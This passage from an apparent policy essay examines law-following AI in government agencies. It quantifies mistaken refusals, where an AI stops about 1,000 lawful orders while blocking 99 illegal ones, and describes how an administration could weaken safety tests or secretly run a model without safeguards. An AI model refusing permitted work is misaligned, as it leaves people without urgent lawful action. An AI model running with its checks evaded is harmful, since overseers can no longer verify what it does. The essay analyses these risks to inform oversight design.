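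Mistaken refusals would be another problem. Suppose an agency's AI receives a million orders, of which 100 are illegal, and refuses 99% of the illegal orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones. It would stop 99 illegal orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, some of which might be urgent. People would have to review the refusals quickly, and a president who could dismiss those reviewers at will could get round the safeguard.

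A law-following system would also obey bad laws, including those that Hitler's cabinet made under the Enabling Act. The Anthropic dispute raises a milder version of this problem, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, Congress also has to change surveillance law, because a system that followed today's law could still carry out that surveillance.

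An administration could weaken the tests or secretly use a version of the model without the safeguards. The tests would be safer with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), because the president cannot dismiss its head. GAO would need engineers who could confirm that the model an agency runs is the one that passed the tests. A foundation could pay for the first tests now, starting with systems that send payments or approve contracts, because the rules for these are clearer than the rules for war.
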